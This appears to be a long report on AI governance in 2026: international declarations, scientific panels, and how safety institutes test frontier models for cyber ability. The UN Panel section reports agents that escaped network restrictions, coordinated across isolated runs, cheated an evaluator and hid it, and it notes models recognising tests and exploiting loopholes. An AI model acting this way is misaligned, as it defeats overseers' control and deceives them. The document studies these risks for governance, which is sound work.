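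The verbs vary in strength. Developers *commit* to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". In September, by contrast, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Developers merely *acknowledge* the risk that users will strip the safeguards from models with published weights. Governments *commit* to give whistleblowers confidential channels, but only *recognise* the need for laws on who pays when an AI system does large-scale damage across borders.

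The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it does not cover copies of a model that other people already have. The developer also decides when to use the mechanism, because the companies agreed on no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French group CeSIA said that the Call lacked enforcement power. The Élysée's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026).

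The Call also includes a promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. For OpenAI and Anthropic, those authorities are mainly American, and the United States has not signed. Neither have China, Google or Meta. Still, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, and two of the leading American developers accepted commitments that their own government did not. The Call is new in that companies and governments signed the same text, though companies had already made safety commitments in Seoul, which the Call mentions. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration of its kind to include company commitments, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

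It is unclear which governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. These three may have endorsed the declaration late, or Dutch officials may have mistaken their attendance at the meeting for signature. Stanciuc still counted six on the evening of 10 November. The British summary of the meeting, the UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), does not mention signing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

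The published texts also differ by one word. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy list "verification" among the matters needing urgent results, but the Canadian copy, which may be an earlier draft, does not. The word changes little in practice, since none of the three sets of commitments includes a way to check whether a government is keeping its promises.

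### Four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact"

Three weeks after the Paris meeting, Burnham told a committee of the British Parliament that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI. The danger Burnham stressed was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute had briefed Burnham on the growing risks in a letter. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a Manchester Compact during the British presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for it:

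- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three guardrails are similar to the Paris Call's provisions on shutdown, disclosure and outside evaluation. The first is more ambitious, though, because Burnham's wording requires a company to know when its model is going wrong as well as to have an off switch. The fourth covers both benefits and misuse but doesn't explain how anyone would show that it had been met.

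Burnham has been more specific than the declarations about AI's benefits, and spoke of cancer and dementia treatment during the Paris meeting. Britain's position has been fairly steady since 2025, when the government refused a text it found vague about security. It now proposes one centred on human control. The British institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

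Nobody has signed the Compact, and on 2 September 2026 all G20 members backed a text that runs counter to it. The Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text, favour separate rules for each sector and advise against new AI regulators, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). A companion text, available in the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity, competitiveness and reindustrialisation. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* doubts that members agree on much, since China had tactical reasons to sign and European officials kept their reservations.

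Britain could avoid an open contradiction, because the guardrails call for "independent experts", who need not work for a new regulator. But it would still be unclear who would give the experts access to a model if its developer refused. American companies build most frontier models, and the American government has said that it wants to encourage AI and not "rein it in".

### The evidence dilemma

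Almost every leader now claims to want both the benefits of AI and control over its risks. After EU leaders met in Dublin in November 2026, the president of the European Council, António Costa, called for maximising AI's opportunities and controlling its risks, as Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports. Leaders disagree about what to do before anyone knows how large the risks are.

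The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI abilities can change within months, while good evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. Governments that act early may impose useless or unnecessary rules and delay products that would have benefited people, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may already have happened or become impossible for them to prevent.

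The dilemma between acting early and waiting has already come up. In 2025, developers added safeguards against biological weapons without having confirmed the danger, so some of those safeguards may have been unnecessary. A government that waited because of Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 judgement on loss of control had only five months until the breach at Hugging Face, even if the judgement was correct.

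Vance and Burnham each prefer the mistake they think governments can undo. Vance would rather regulate too little, because a country can add rules later, but an industry that regulation kills "just as it's taking off" may not come back. Burnham fears a "tipping point" after which people might no longer be able to guarantee control, and would rather start with rules that prove too strict, since a country can relax them. More evidence about past harms would not settle this, because they disagree about which losses would be permanent.

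The dilemma is less severe for measures that produce evidence. Testing and incident reporting take resources, but governments can use the results to judge whether they need stricter rules. This may be why so many of the declarations include these measures, while fewer include limits on what companies may build.

### Author's illustration: who should decide on a month of testing?

Even governments that agree on the size of a risk can disagree about testing, because they do not share the benefits and harms equally. Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing a finished frontier model for a month would lose the world 10 units of benefit through delay. Testing would also cut the chance of an accident that does 3,000 units of harm by 1 percentage point, reducing expected harm by 30 units. If the company's home state would receive 60% of the benefits and suffer 10% of the harm, testing would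 lose it 6 units of benefit and spare it only 3 units of expected harm, even though the world as a whole would gain.

| | Benefits lost to delay | Expected harm avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| All other states | 4 | 27 | +23 |
| World | 10 | 30 | +20 |

With the test, the home state would lose 6 and gain 3, so it lets the company release the model untested. The other states would lose 4 and gain 27. The world is therefore 20 worse off without the test, even though nobody misjudged the risk.

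The home state would test too little if it decided alone, and the other states would test too much, which is a reason for them to decide together. Testing is worthwhile for the world if it cuts the chance of the accident by more than a third of a percentage point (10 ÷ 3,000). The home state wants testing only above 2 points (6 ÷ 300), but the others want it from about 0.15 points (4 ÷ 2,700). If testing cut the chance by 0.2 points, for instance, the other states would demand it because they would lose 4 and gain 5.4, even though it would cost the world 10 and save it only 6.

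The others can also give the home state a reason to test. If they offer it something worth 5, it gains 2 overall and they still gain 18. They could offer money, easier access to their markets, or testers who shorten the delay.

Two states that both build frontier models may not need a payment to agree on testing. Suppose each has a model like this one, and all the costs and benefits fall on the two states. If they agree to test both models, each loses 3 from its own test and gains 23 from the other's. Each could still gain 3 by skipping its own test, so they would need a way to check that both tests were done. Most signatories of these declarations have no frontier developers, so they are in a weak bargaining position because they have no test of their own to offer in exchange.

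The result depends heavily on the home state's 10% share of the harm. If that share were above 20%, the state would test out of self-interest. A government that expects an accident to harm its own country first therefore has less need for an international agreement, and evidence about where the harm would fall may change its policy more than evidence about the total harm.

The example leaves out competition. If a month's delay lets a rival overtake, the home state loses more than 6, and the rival's untested model may bring back some of the risk. The example also adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them, which Kant and Lee object to. A 10 made up of delayed cancer treatment is not the same as a 10 made up of delayed advertising revenue. Some governments would accept a loss far greater than 30 to avoid a small chance of a catastrophe from which there is no recovery, but nobody can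 currently measure a 1-point cut in such a chance. A month of testing would at least give governments a better estimate for the next model, a benefit that the 30 does not include.

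## How governments agree on the scientific evidence

Two groups of scientists now assess the evidence on AI for many governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments at the Bletchley summit requested. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. Governments cannot change the text of either group's reports, so a government that supports this work has accepted the procedure for producing them but not their findings.

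### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, about a year after the first. More than 30 writers from universities and research groups drafted it. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat.

The writers summarise existing research. For the second edition, they added scenarios and forecasts using new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers decide which comments to take up, "where appropriate".

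Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members they nominate along with bodies such as the EU and the OECD. The members give technical feedback but have no veto. The published list of nominating governments includes China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States, although researchers at several American universities helped write the text. An American official who dislikes a finding can therefore point out that the United States had no nominee on the panel.

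### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues are on firmer ground about what models can do than about how often they cause harm.

| Subject | Finding | How sure the writers are |
|---|---|---|
| Software work | Agents complete some tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier | Reliable for some tasks, with failures on seemingly simpler ones |
| Scams, blackmail and faked intimate images | Criminals use AI for all of these | Well documented, but few data on how common or severe |
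| Manipulation | AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing | Shown in experiments |
| Biological weapons | Several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices | Unresolved |
| Testing before release | Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | Observed; dangerous abilities "could" go unnoticed |
| Progress to 2030 | It may slow, continue or speed up sharply | All three plausible |

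The finding about testing weakens some of the other findings. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a reassuring result may show little beyond how the model behaves in tests.

### How the UN Panel works

The General Assembly adopted the Panel's terms without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, from the Philippines, as co-chairs. According to Mila, the 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

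The panel's members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Like the Safety Report, it synthesises existing research. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the result as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Its account of the process mentions no outside review of the draft and leaves wider consultation with external experts until later, whereas the Safety Report lists dozens of outside reviewers.

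Governments disagreed over how much they should influence the Panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. The resolution includes no such council. Instead, the co-chairs hear governments' views in the Assembly up to twice a year, and the Panel's findings need no UN approval.

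Governments still control the Panel's future. The Assembly may decide whether the Panel's terms continue at the session that opens in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Panel. A panel that displeased enough governments could lose its mandate even if none of them had edited its reports.

### What the Panel found in July

The preliminary report mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. When Bengio presented the report, he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. His statement is about a lack of proof and does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

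Where studies conflict, the Panel reports both findings. Employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, whereas Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel treats the difference as evidence that a country's institutions shape how AI affects work. That may well be true, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed occupations, so the two results may not measure the same thing.

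The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also lists questions it cannot yet answer confidently, such as how much AI raises the risk that someone deliberately causes a pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from codes of ethics to laws, but found little evidence on how well they work.

### The September brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (21 September 2026), covers the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its firmest findings are that the agents got round network restrictions between May and July, communicated across test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*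 reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group.

The Panel distinguishes this behaviour from ordinary error. Models usually make fewer mistakes as they become more competent. But when a capable agent pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want, more competence can make matters worse, because the agent gets better at reaching that goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's conclusion that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once.

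The Panel draws two lessons from the incident. The immediate one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, a problem companies know how to fix. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. There is no reliable remedy for this yet.

The brief draws on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. A single well-documented incident cannot show how common such behaviour is, and the Panel notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

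### From the Panel to the Global Dialogue

The Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, summarize each meeting. Governments do not have to agree on any text until 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult them on "common understandings" about priorities. The result will contribute to the review of the Global Digital Compact. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI.

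The first session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The delegations had received the preliminary report five days earlier. Before the session, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered the full text in English and French, but only the executive summary in all six UN languages.

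Most participants had settled their priorities well before that. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, which means developing the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and shape AI. Most other groups put safety first. In Geneva, the American representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. The EU wanted governments to start from independent scientific evidence they can trust, and cautioned against a race to the bottom.

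The session produced a Co-Chairs' Summary but no negotiated agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Both are closer to what governments had already asked for than to the Panel's warning about safeguards, so there is little sign that the new evidence changed their priorities.

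Tanner and colleagues summarise a later meeting of specialists, where several participants saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, called the Dialogue a rare opportunity when other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. Unless the Assembly renews that mandate, the Panel will spend the last part of its term without the forum it was set up to inform.

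### Comparison with the UN climate panel

The Panel aims to be for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is for the climate, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). The two bodies' procedures differ a great deal.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in choosing people | Nominate advisers, not writers | Appoint all 40 members | Nominate authors, whom an elected bureau selects |
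| Time between main reports | About a year | A year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years |
| Governments' power over the text | Comments from their nominees | None | Approve the summary line by line |
| Evidence that companies hold privately | Much | Much | Little |

IPCC scientists write the full report, and governments then go through its summary for policymakers line by line until they all accept it. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. The process is slow and encourages cautious wording, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later. No government has approved any sentence from the UN Panel or the Safety Report in this way.

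It may matter even more that an AI company can keep a test result secret. An oil company cannot do the same with the temperature of the atmosphere, because governments and universities measure it themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that, apart from some disclosures that the law requires, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The companies being evaluated also design most of the methods for assessing safety. Independent outsiders do such assessments in medicine and aviation, but confidence in AI's safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

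The General Assembly gave the Panel no power to demand data. After the September brief, Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel, but they can decline. Line-by-line approval by governments would not solve this problem, since most governments have no better access to the data than the Panel.

### Author's illustration: how fast a report goes out of date

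The Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that length doubles every d months, a figure t months old is too low by a factor of 2^(t/d).

If an annual report's figures are two months old when it comes out, and governments rely on it for the next 12 months, the figures will be 14 months old by the end. They will be too low by a factor of 4 if the doubling time is seven months, and by a factor of about 11 if it is four. For a brief published two months after the events, the factor is only 1.2 to 1.4. On the IPCC's schedule of about six and a half years, it would be more than 2,000 even at the slower rate. Nobody knows how long the doubling will last, so this is not a forecast, but it is enough to rule out the IPCC's timetable. Climate reports go out of date much more slowly, because the amount of carbon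 dioxide in the atmosphere rises by only a few per cent in the same period.

### Are the reports late, duplicated or one-sided?

The reports lag behind the models. In February, Bengio and colleagues described agents that could reliably do some half-hour tasks. By July, the Panel expected agents to complete tasks of days or weeks soon if the trend continued. Its members accept that any snapshot needs revision, so they issue briefs between the annual reports. Briefs are faster to produce but are checked less. The September brief came out as an "advance unedited version", whereas the IPCC's long cycle leaves time to review drafts extensively.

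A report can identify the right danger even when its numbers are outdated. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Bengio said a key emerging risk was autonomous agents that work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). OpenAI's agents did all of this within five months. Governments were better prepared if they had read the Safety Report for its explanation of how risks arise rather than for its benchmark scores.

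The charge of duplication is partly fair. Tanner and colleagues point out that both groups cover labour markets, biosecurity, personal autonomy, cyberattacks and deepfake harassment. Bengio leads the Report and co-chairs the Panel, and two of the Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also Panel members. The Panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report for several central claims, including the one about developers' goodwill. Governments should therefore not count agreement between the two as two independent confirmations.

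Bengio and colleagues reply that they narrowed the 2026 edition to complement the Panel's work. That edition covers "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition included. This reduces the overlap but makes the Report lean more towards one set of risks. Bengio and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and they acknowledge that AI also brings significant benefits.

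The Panel's wider scope covers harms that a report on frontier risks could easily miss. One of its examples involves Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an error that could kill a patient even though it involves no frontier ability.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel's framing hides the people who design and deploy AI. However, the Panel's preliminary report names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm. The September brief also partly meets the objection, since it blames overlooked security practices and training methods, both of which are company choices.

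The co-chairs also declined to recommend policies. Bengio said recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" the Panel's ability to provide evidence (Global Issues, *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*, 2026). Avoiding recommendations protects the members from one kind of pressure, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the Panel has not yet shown how it secures its independence.

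The Panel has some safeguards. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. However, the resolution requires the UN to publish donations to the Panel but not those disclosures. The preliminary report names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but lists the members by country, without their employers. Because the Panel depends on what AI companies choose to reveal, publishing the disclosures would be an easy way to answer the critics.

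## How an institute tests a model and advises its government

The UN panel must rely largely on what developers publish or choose to share. Several developers let AI safety institutes test their models directly, sometimes before release. The main examples of these institutes are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the centre's published work appeared under the older name.

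One British evaluation shows most of the steps in testing a model and advising a government. On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a test in which OpenAI's models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the hardest hacking test AISI had built.

### Getting hold of the model

Pre-release evaluation starts with a voluntary agreement between the institute and the developer. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and research. They build on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. It did not break the total down by model or risk, so the figure is little help in judging how thorough the tests were.

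AISI also relies on developers voluntarily giving it access to their models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before the public release, according to a Cabinet Office statement in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. But the Financial Times reported at about the same time that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

Which version of a model testers receive matters as much as the agreement to give them access. The developer of a commercial model usually trains it to refuse some requests, adds filters that scan questions and answers, and monitors accounts for abuse. If testers ask such a model to write an attack and it refuses, they learn something about the refusal but not whether the model could have written the attack. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled.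 Testers also need the protected version, so they can measure how well its safeguards work by trying to bypass them as an attacker would.

CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government can take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists CAISI convenes from several agencies.

Testers need no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, but they may have to wait for its weights to be published. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could run only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted at that point.

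### Choosing a risk and turning it into a task

Governments decide roughly what an institute looks for. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, ministers told it to focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the technology department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute's original 2023 plan had included bias.

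The American centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It also examines rivals' systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and tracks how the United States is doing in the international AI competition. Its tests of Chinese models therefore serve both to assess risks and to compare the two countries' progress. A foreign government might suspect that the competition biases the results, so it helps that British testers shared the work on Kimi K3.

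"Cyberattack" is much too broad a category to test directly, so AISI uses two kinds of test. Narrow tasks each test one skill at one of four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. Narrow tasks need few resources, so AISI can run many of them, but a model that passes them may still fail to combine those skills in a full attack. The ranges are meant to show whether it can.

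AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which took five months to build. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research. AISI designed it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

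The biggest change from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route to the target. If every model had failed, nobody would have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no route to the target. A success is much easier to interpret, because the model must have found a route the builders had not planted.

Chemistry requires a different kind of task, since the same procedure can often make a medicine or a poison. The company Scale AI built a test called DualChem with the American centre. It has 600 questions about realistic work such as designing molecules, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models were right roughly half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even after identifying a possible harmful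 use. Contrary to Scale's expectation, they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. For Zero Energy, AISI gave each model a computer with standard hacking tools and a network connection, but no login. Each model received its objective and no hints. Software around the model, called scaffolding, let it run commands, read the results and keep working for hours.

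Testers also have to decide how many tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) a model may read and write before they stop it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, it would probably have reported that the model could not do the task.

AISI acknowledged that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. It did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker. Researchers usually measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary sources such as a search engine. Uplift matters especially for biological and chemical weapons, where a person still has to do the laboratory work. Methods for measuring it vary, and on 24 November 2026 the American centre asked for public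 comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### Scoring, and the latest results

To pass Zero Energy, a model had to submit the password hash of the chief administrator account in the research network. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can reuse this kind to log in. A model cannot guess the hash or pass by giving a persuasive answer. But a model that gets nine-tenths of the way scores the same as one that never starts. The Last Ones gives credit for each of its 32 steps, so it shows progress before any model completes them all.

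| Test | Tester | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, published December 2026 | AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs; median cost $168 |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs; median cost $429 |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved |
| The Last Ones, published July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Best American models | 28.5 of 32 steps on average |
| | | Kimi K3 | 17 steps on average; solved in 1 of 10 runs |
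| | | GLM-5.2 | 11 steps on average |
| ExploitBench, published July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Score of 32% |
| | | GLM-5.2 | Score of 24% |

Twelve successes out of twelve is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still get twelve in a row in about one of every 20 sets of twelve attempts. Chance can hardly explain the large gap between this result and GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the results show a rapid advance in cyber ability since April.

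The models also worked in a way that AISI had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

A misconfigured router in the test set-up helped both models by letting them pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. Zero Energy therefore tested what an intruder can do after getting in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans a new version with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

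AISI wanted readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is fair for the models' skill, since more effort could only have brought out more of it, but it would be wrong for the danger to a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to notice an attack and respond. Its machines lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. However, real networks contain old equipment and real users, which can make an attacker's job easier.

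Peter Haigh, a deputy technology chief at the National Cyber Security Centre, called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team.

The Kimi K3 results bear on a different worry, how far models that anyone can download lag behind the best. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and a model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and its one success on The Last Ones means that a downloadable model can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself.

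### What the developer may change before release

An institute reports its findings to the developer while there is still time to act on them. In the last weeks before release, the developer cannot easily remove a skill from a finished model, but it can strengthen the safeguards around the model, restrict who may use it, or delay the release.

Outside testing has its most visible effect on safeguards. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and the developer then tries to block them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing followed by repairs. OpenAI reruns old attacks to make sure they no longer work. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better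 than GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI's record suggests that this work makes attacks harder but not impossible. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers its first two years of testing, compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break the newer one's safeguards. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

The developer decides whether the repairs are good enough. OpenAI judged that both Astra models had reached its "critical" level of cyber ability, a threshold the company sets itself. AISI's findings support that judgement, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, but OpenAI alone decided that its safeguards were strong enough for release. CAISI describes the improvements that follow from its own agreements as "voluntary".

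### Advice to ministers

An institute also advises its own government. In Britain, the institute has a direct link to the prime minister. The government made AISI's chief technology officer the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, and the adviser works part of the time in Downing Street and part at the institute, as announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025).

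How the American centre advises its government is harder to follow. According to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, the centre stopped publishing its regular assessments in August 2026 and has no permanent director. Former officials said that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could tone down unwelcome findings. The centre still published DualChem and the draft guide on uplift after August, but these concern methods of testing more than the dangers of a particular new model.

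The most consequential British advice so far is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, a four-page letter from AISI's two directors about AI systems that build their successors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It is dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day. The directors wrote that the prospect of this happening without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They believed that, on the current course, AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

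Inc. Russia gives the figures behind this conclusion:

- In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision. In February the share had been below 1%.
- AI had a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, but the company had not yet seen a new model developed entirely without people.
- The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

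The directors' argument does not depend on full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company will have to use other AI systems to check them. Any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models, which would then help to build the one after. On this account, human control could weaken gradually, without the company ever deciding to give it up.

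De Zoete and Burnikell described themselves as "highly uncertain". They said progress might slow for lack of computing power or new training data, or because models are poor at interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that many of the statistics are developers' estimates of their own work. Moreover, the figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. A researcher with six days of AI labour a day will not make six times as many discoveries if every experiment has to wait for the same computers.

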